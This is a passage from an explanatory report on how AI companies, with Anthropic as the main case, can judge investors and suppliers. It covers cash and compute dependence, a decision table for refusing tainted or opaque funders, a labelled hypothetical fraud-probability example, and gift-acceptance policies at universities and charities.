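Information limits are also incomplete here, because Google would learn a lot about Anthropic's business through its cloud marketplace even if Anthropic withheld all its board papers. Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft produced about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. Anthropic acknowledges that these arrangements let the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms.

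Lichtenberg compares the non-voting stakes to Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting shares when Apple was close to bankruptcy, and in the same agreement Apple made Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers. Microsoft didn't need votes because it got what it wanted through the commercial deal.

The strongest reason for Amazon and Google not to abuse their position is that they could lose a lot of money. Their Anthropic shares were worth about $260 billion more at the offer price than the two companies had paid. Cutting off Anthropic's computing power would destroy much of that gain, break a contract and send customers to competitors. Zinner cautions that a supplier's contractual rights don't prove that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. But Google could favour its own Gemini models when new chips are scarce, without cutting Anthropic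 off. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may put their own needs first, and it might struggle to prove that a late delivery was deliberate.

### How to measure dependence on one funder

A board can estimate a funder's leverage with two fractions, both for the next 12 months:

cash dependence = cash expected from the funder ÷ all the cash the company needs

computing dependence = computing capacity from the funder ÷ all the capacity the company plans to use

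The first fraction, cash dependence, should include loans and sales through the funder's marketplace as well as investment. For example, a smaller AI company might need $4 billion next year and expect a $1 billion instalment from a cloud company and $600 million from sales on that company's marketplace, making its cash dependence 40%. If the cloud company owns only 8% of the AI company's shares, all non-voting, it appears on the cap table as a minor shareholder. But if it also supplies 70% of the AI company's chips, it could stop most of the company's work.

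The board should look at the higher fraction, because running out of either cash or computing power is enough to stop a training run. It should also ask how long a replacement would take. If the company has $3 billion in the bank, it can cover the missing $1.6 billion for a year. Savings help less with missing chips, since other suppliers may have promised their chips to someone else.

Anthropic now seems to depend little on any one investor for cash. It has about $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026. All of Amazon's conditional $15 billion would cover 21% of that, and Google's remaining $10 billion would cover 14%. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale, so it could pay all of these commitments without money from Amazon or Google. Marketplace sales matter more. They make up 44% of revenue, or about $30 billion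 a year at the third quarter's rate, divided among three cloud companies. If a marketplace dropped Anthropic, some of those customers would buy from it directly, but probably not all.

Dependence on computing suppliers is harder to estimate because Anthropic hasn't published how much capacity each will provide next year. Spreading each contract's minimum payments evenly over its term gives a rough estimate. For SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, the table uses the monthly bill Anthropic expects once all the capacity has arrived.

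| Supplier | Basis | Yearly amount | Share of these four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | $3.1 billion a month | about $37 billion | 52% |
| Google | $121.3 billion over 7.3 years | about $17 billion | 23% |
| Amazon | $110 billion over 10 years | about $11 billion | 15% |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion over about 7 years | about $6 billion | 9% |

These percentages could be well off. Anthropic may spend more than the minimum, payments may rise over time, a dollar buys different amounts of capacity from different suppliers, and the table leaves out chips that Anthropic leases from Broadcom. The result for SpaceXAI still deserves attention because SpaceX competes with Anthropic through xAI and wasn't among the seven partners that bought non-voting stock. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice.

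The short notice period lets Anthropic leave a contract it no longer needs, but it could also give Anthropic only three months to replace a very large supplier. Share terms can't help with this. Anthropic could negotiate for SpaceXAI to give longer notice than Anthropic has to, or for capacity to be reduced gradually instead of ending suddenly. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. These would make it less dependent on companies that rent out data centres, though it would still have to buy chips from a supplier.

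## Deciding whether to refuse the money

Most boards will finish their checks with mixed findings. They may know who owns a fund and where most of its money came from, but also have one bad reference and one question the fund keeps avoiding. They then need to decide which findings should end the deal, which they can address in the contract and which need more investigation.

Charities in England and Wales have a rough version of such a scale. Civil Society's *Key considerations when deciding whether to accept or refuse a donation* explains that they must refuse money that comes from an illegal source or has an illegal condition attached, and will probably have to refuse a donation that would undermine their independence. Otherwise, the Charity Commission's *New guidance for charities facing decisions about donations* (2024) says trustees should start from the position that they will accept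 the money. A company selling shares has no such duty to a would-be investor, so its board can refuse on weaker grounds.

| Finding | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions bar the deal | refuse | the law leaves no choice |
| The investor won't name its beneficial owner | refuse | the board can't rule out sanctions or stolen money |
| Records show that the money belongs to someone else | refuse | the real owners may claim it back |
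| The funder forged a document or lied about ownership | refuse | the board can't rely on the funder's other answers |
| The funder has a conviction for fraud, theft, violence or abuse | refuse | the deal would lend the funder the company's good name |
| A state fund's head also runs a surveillance service, and the government uses technology against its critics | refuse, unless the board can defend an exception in writing | the company would enrich people who might misuse its products |
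| The funder wants a board seat, vetoes or technical information | accept on conditions | share terms can withhold all of these |
| The funder also owns shares in competitors | accept on conditions | the company can limit what it shares, and with whom |
| The company would depend on later instalments | accept on conditions | full payment at closing removes the pressure |
| An unfamiliar affiliate will send the money | keep checking | the reason may be tax, or a hidden payer |
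| The funder also holds customers' deposits | keep checking | an independent accountant can establish whose money it is |
| Several former colleagues independently call the funder dishonest | keep checking, or refuse if other money is available | documents may confirm or refute them |

A company that keeps checking a funder needs a deadline, or the funder can wait until the company is too short of cash to say no. Under St John's College, Oxford's *Gift Acceptance Policy and Due Diligence Process* (2026), an advisory group recommends declining a gift if it can't get a satisfactory answer to any of its questions. An AI company can set a date before the deal closes, after which an unanswered question counts as a reason to refuse.

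### What share terms can cure

A board can test whether conditions would help by imagining that the funder has paid in full and has no votes, board seat or access to information. If that would remove the problem, the problem is the funder's influence, and share terms can probably deal with it.

Stolen money fails this test, as it did with FTX's Anthropic shares, because its owners never signed the contract. A funder's promise to compensate the company for any fraud doesn't help much either, since the funder will probably be bankrupt when the company tries to collect.

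Taking away an investor's vote doesn't solve a sanctions problem, because a non-voting share is still property. If the owner stays hidden, the board doesn't know whose influence it is trying to limit, and the owner could be a competitor or an official of a government the company has decided to avoid.

Contract terms can only partly protect a company's reputation. A company can forbid a funder to use the company's name in publicity, but Epstein claimed credit for MIT projects despite MIT's conditions. Share terms don't stop an investor from making a profit, so they don't address the objection that the company is enriching a bad person.

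### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose 1% of possible funders are frauds. A warning sign, such as an auditor nobody has heard of, appears in 60% of the frauds and 10% of the honest funders. Accepting a fraud would cost the company $400 million in lawsuits, lost contracts and emergency fundraising. Refusing the money would cost $100 million because the next-best offer is worse.

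In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 funders, 100 are frauds, and a particular warning sign appears in 60 of the frauds and 990 of the 9,900 honest funders. A funder with the sign therefore has a 60 in 1,050 chance of being a fraud, or about 6%. If a second, unrelated sign is equally informative, 36 frauds and 99 honest funders show both, and the chance that a funder with both signs is a fraud rises to about 27%.

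The board loses $100 million for certain if it refuses, and $400 million multiplied by the probability of fraud, on average, if it accepts. The two are equal at the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of refusing ÷ cost of fraud = 100 ÷ 400 = 25%

| What the board has seen | Frauds | Honest funders | Probability of fraud | Average loss from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | $4 million |
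| One sign | 60 | 990 | 5.7% | $23 million |
| Two unrelated signs | 36 | 99 | 26.7% | $107 million |
| Two loosely related signs | 36 | 198 | 15.4% | $62 million |
| Two signs that always appear together | 60 | 990 | 5.7% | $23 million |

On these numbers, the board should accept a funder with one sign and refuse, by a small margin, one with two unrelated signs. But warning signs are often related. An honest fund in a small tax haven may well use a small local auditor, so an unfamiliar auditor is less surprising once the board knows about the offshore address. In the fourth row, 20% of honest funders with the first sign also have the second, instead of 10%. That brings the probability well below 25% and reverses the decision.

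The last row covers signs that reflect the same fact, such as two references repeating one person's story. Before counting a second sign, the board should ask how often an honest funder with the first sign would also have the second.

### How this compares with real frauds

The 1% base rate is close to the measured rate of fraud among American investment managers. Dimmock and Gerken (2011), in *Finding Bernie Madoff*, studied the mandatory filings of 13,853 registered investment advisers from 2001 to 2006. In 517 of 53,994 yearly records, or just under 1%, the firm went on to commit a fraud against its clients that regulators later detected.

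They built a statistical model from what the firms had disclosed, such as past violations, conflicts of interest and the kinds of clients they served. When set to flag 5% of the honest records, the model caught 150 of the 517 frauds and raised 2,673 false alarms. So only about 5% of the flagged records were frauds, almost the same share as for one sign in the invented example. Still, the frauds it caught accounted for over 40% of the dollar losses, excluding the huge Madoff and Stanford frauds. Searching public filings takes little effort, so it is worth doing even though most of the firms it flags will be honest.

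Some of the signs in the filings are also related to each other. A firm has to report its affiliates' violations along with its own, so large financial groups report more violations, including trivial ones. One hedge fund manager had to disclose a criminal conviction because an executive at an affiliated broker had been in a bar fight. A board that treated "past violations" and "many affiliates" as separate signs would count the group's size twice.

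The true rate of fraud is probably higher than 1%, because the study counted only discovered frauds, and the median one had lasted five and a half years. The model also did much worse on firms with no past violations to report. In a later dataset, Dimmock, Farizo and Gerken (2018) found that fraud by rogue employees was easier to predict than fraud across a whole firm. This makes prediction less useful to a company choosing a funder, since its main worry is dishonesty at the top.

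### Costs outside the calculation

The break-even depends on the cost of refusing. If another investor is ready to offer nearly the same terms, refusing might cost only $20 million. The break-even then falls to 5%, and a single warning sign is enough to justify refusing. If refusing would close the company at a cost of $400 million, the break-even is 100%, and the calculation never supports refusing. Boards should therefore apply the disqualifiers in the decision table first and use the calculation only for cases the table leaves open. Otherwise, the companies most desperate for money would use the calculation to justify taking it from the worst investors.

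An average can also mislead a company that couldn't survive the loss. A startup in that position has reason to refuse at well below 25%.

The $400 million includes only what the company would lose. It leaves out the customers whose deposits paid for the shares, and they had no say in the deal.

The board can usually investigate before it accepts or refuses. Suppose it has seen two unrelated warning signs and can pay for a check of bank records. The check catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest funders. Without it, the board's best choice is to refuse, at a cost of $100 million. If the board runs the check and refuses only the funders it flags, the average loss falls to about $46 million. The check is therefore worth up to $54 million, far more than accountants would charge. If the board had seen only one sign, the check would be worth about $9 million, so checking is most valuable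 when the board is close to undecided.

### The case for taking tainted money

Even if a funder can prove the money is legally theirs, the board may object to how they earned it or to what else they have done. Ethicists call this tainted money, and most of their writing on it is about gifts to charities, museums and universities.

Prospect's *Should charities accept money from ethically dubious donors?* (2019) recounts that General Booth, the founder of the Salvation Army, supposedly said he would take any money he could get and "wash it clean with the grateful tears of widows and orphans". His argument is strongest when a gift leaves a bad person poorer and someone in need better off. It doesn't cover stolen money, because the victims have a better claim to it than any charity.

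Booth's argument is also weaker for an investment than for a gift, because a successful investment makes the funder richer, as MGX's investment in Anthropic has. An AI company that relies on it has to claim that the good its work does outweighs the harm the funder will do with the profits. That may be true, but the people making the claim want the money, and nobody will be able to check it for years.

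Another argument for accepting the money is that a less careful competitor might take it instead, in which case the funder profits anyway and the world may be worse off. This is convincing when the competitor is short of cash. But if investors are already queuing to fund the competitor, the funder will mostly displace another investor, who can then buy shares in the company that refused. Both companies could end up with about as much money as before, but with different shareholders.

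Amodei argued in his 2025 memo that refusing money weakens the careful company itself. To test this, a board can ask what it would cancel without this funder. The argument has weight if the company would lose a safety team or half a training run, but very little if the round would close a week later with other investors. The Charity Commission asks trustees to weigh the risks of refusing, including the effect on services and future donations, as seriously as the risks of accepting.

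### The case against

A company can be complicit in a wrong if accepting an investor's money helps that investor continue the wrong or profit from it. Current abuses are therefore a stronger reason to refuse than past ones. St John's, for example, will consider a gift from a donor whose unacceptable activities have clearly stopped.

Complicity is also more serious when the recipient exists to prevent the wrong. Prospect points out that people could see an addiction charity that takes money from the Sacklers, whose company sold the opioid OxyContin, differently from an art gallery that does the same. By the same reasoning, a company founded to make AI safe should be more reluctant than a chipmaker to take money from a government that uses AI against dissidents.

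A funder can also use the deal to launder his reputation. Quartz's *Is it ever OK to take donations from people like Jeffrey Epstein?* reports that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, argued after the Epstein scandal that institutions may take a criminal's money if they keep the donation anonymous, because it then does nothing for the donor's reputation. In the same article, Sievers replied that a nonprofit that hides a donor to protect its own reputation violates the public's trust. The philosopher Kate Manne was angry that Lessig's essay never mentioned the girls Epstein had abused, according to *NPP 184 with Lawrence Lessig on Joi Ito, the MIT Media Lab*.

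Lessig is right that secrecy can deny a donor publicity, but it also stops colleagues from objecting, as MIT found. Harvard has since adopted a stricter rule that it won't accept a gift anonymously unless it would accept it publicly, according to Harvard Magazine's *New Harvard gift policy and more* (2020). This is a good rule for AI companies too, because a large shareholder's name is likely to come out eventually.

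The last objection is that taking the money may lead other companies to do the same. Rahwan and Leuker point out in *When tainted money should fund public goods* that when one institution overlooks a donor's conduct, others may follow. MIT Media Lab staff and Amodei both cited what others were already doing. A safety-focused company has more influence than most, because others can say that if even the careful company took the money, they may as well. An agreement among companies on a few disqualifiers would reduce the pressure to follow, although they would need legal advice on whether competition law allows it.

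### What the public and fundraisers accept

In experiments published in 2023, Rahwan and Leuker asked Americans whether an institution should accept various donations. Two of the studies included 2,019 and 2,566 members of the public, and another included 694 professional fundraisers.

| Donor | Public who would accept | Fundraisers who would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of investment fraud, giving money from the crime | 18% | not asked |
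| Convicted of sexual assault, giving other money | 36% | not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, giving other money | 52% | not asked |
| Convicted of investment fraud, source of money unclear | 52% | 37% |
| Heads a company with disputed conduct but no recent convictions | 84% | 80% |

People cared a lot about where the money came from, which supports checking the source separately from the donor. Anonymity made only a small difference. Both groups were warier of donations linked to foreign governments than of comparable donations from individuals, especially when human rights abuses were involved.

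The fundraisers were more cautious about large gifts than small ones. Half of them would take $100,000 from a tainted donor, compared with 67% who would take $100. If a large enough sum could overcome their doubts, one would expect the opposite. But $100,000 is tiny compared with an AI funding round, and nobody in the experiments stood to lose a job by refusing. A board can use the results to judge what might cause an outcry, but not to decide what is right.

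### What universities put in their policies

Rahwan and Leuker also surveyed 52 fundraisers about their own institutions. Half had dealt with a tainted donor, but only 18 worked somewhere with a policy on such donors, and four of those policies banned gifts from criminals.

When MIT took Epstein's money, its committee responsible for gifts was defunct, according to an opinion article in The Harvard Crimson. MIT's new rules sort questions into red lights and yellow lights. Fisher and Suri (2020), who chaired the two committees behind the reform, recommended in *The Ad Hoc Committees on Principles and Processes* that any red light stop a gift, subject to appeal, and that a yellow light lead to careful discussion.

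The red lights for individuals in MIT's *Guidelines for Outside Engagements* (2021) include support for gross human rights violations, and a felony conviction or an indictment that hasn't been cleared. Mitigating circumstances can reduce the felony question to a yellow light. Any company could use three of the yellow-light questions, which ask whether it would disclose the money publicly, defend taking it, and let the person visit and meet its staff. MIT's vice presidents would have struggled to answer yes to any of these about Epstein in 2013.

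Screening every gift was manageable at MIT. During a six-month trial, a senior committee reviewed about 150 gifts and a staff group reviewed nearly 600 smaller ones, according to MIT's *Future of gift acceptance*. The university then made the committee permanent. MIT didn't say how many gifts either group refused, so the trial shows that the process can handle the volume, but not how strict it is. An AI company with thirty or forty investors in a round has far fewer cases to review.

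The University of Bristol's *Acceptance and refusal of donations policy* (2026) requires a preliminary screening for gifts of £25,000 or more and a full report for those above £100,000. Bristol adds up everything a donor has given over five years, so donors can't stay below a threshold by splitting a large gift into small ones. Staff can refuse a gift if they reasonably judge that accepting it would do the university more harm than refusing it, even if the case isn't overwhelming.

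Relying on earlier checks of a funder is common but would be dangerous for an AI company. St John's, for example, assumes it will approve a later gift from a donor it has accepted before, unless circumstances have changed, and reassesses its largest donors every five years. A funder's finances can collapse between funding rounds, so a company should repeat the main checks each time.

### Writing the rules and choosing who decides

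A board should adopt its policy before it starts raising money. Once an investor has made an offer, people will argue about whether the policy applies to that investor, and those who want the money will find reasons why it doesn't. The policy can be short, but it needs to state what disqualifies an investor, what to ask investors who aren't disqualified, what size of investment triggers each level of checking, and which person or committee decides.

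Whoever decides shouldn't have a stake in the funding round. At MIT, the head of fundraising now advises the gift committee but isn't a member. St John's is less careful, because its director of development sits on the five-person group that votes on large gifts, and the fundraiser who manages the relationship with the donor writes the report. Bristol requires anyone with a conflict of interest to withdraw.

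This is harder to arrange at a startup, where almost every director owns shares and benefits from a higher price. A committee of two or three independent directors is probably the best available option. It should exclude the executives negotiating the round and anyone with personal or business ties to the funder. The finance chief can present the case for accepting, but shouldn't vote. The committee needs the power to stop the deal, since executives under pressure can ignore advice.

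The committee should write down its reasons whether it accepts or refuses the money. Fisher and Suri recommended recording minority opinions too, and using past decisions as precedents. A board that has refused one fund for hiding its owners will find it harder to excuse a richer fund that does the same. The record should list what the committee knew, what it couldn't find out and what would have changed its mind. It may also serve as evidence of good faith in a clawback suit.

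The company can refuse in one sentence, saying that it has decided not to accept the investment. Listing its suspicions could lead to an argument, or perhaps a defamation claim, and could expose a confidential source. If the lawyers find evidence of a crime or a sanctions violation, they should consider separately whether the company has to report it.

### A second funder and a plan for failure

A committee with full formal power to refuse an investment may be unable to use it if the company would then run out of money. The company should keep a second source of funding in reserve until the first investor's money has arrived and the checks are complete. This could be another investor, a loan it can draw on, or a commitment from existing shareholders to cover a few months of costs. In the invented example, a good reserve lowered the cost of refusing from $100 million to $20 million, so a company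 could sensibly pay several million dollars in fees for one.

Term sheets often bar a company from negotiating with other investors for several weeks, so the board has to arrange the reserve before it signs one, or insist on an exception that applies if the funder fails a check. It should also delay signing leases that depend on the new money.

If money arrives before the checks are finished, the company shouldn't spend it. The University of Leicester's *Philanthropic gift acceptance policy* provides for a suspense account, which holds a gift until the university formally accepts it. An AI company can use an escrow account, where an independent agent holds the money until both sides meet their conditions.

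Some funders will pass every check and be disgraced later. In 2026, Harvard widened an investigation of its Epstein ties to include other donors after the government released more documents, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s Epstein Probe Widened*. By the time a funder is disgraced, the recipient has usually spent the money, and fundraisers agree that returning it is much more disruptive than refusing it would have been, Prospect reports. Bristol can return a gift it has accepted only if the law or the gift's terms allow it.

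An investment contract should therefore say what happens if a disqualifier comes to light. It could give the company the right to cancel unpaid instalments, end the funder's access to information and buy back the shares. The company should pay a fair price for them, because buying shares cheaply from an insolvent funder could itself lead to a clawback. A bankruptcy court may also block some of these rights, so lawyers need to check them in advance.

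The board should also decide who will act on the first day. Someone has to freeze any unspent money, preserve every email and document about the funder, and work out how long the company can operate without the next instalment. Someone else should prepare a statement for staff and customers and have lawyers check it before it goes out. Mondaq's *Epstein files highlight reputational and legal risks of problematic benefactors* gives charities the same advice. The company shouldn't return money to the funder until its lawyers have established who owns it, because it may belong to the funder's customers or creditors.
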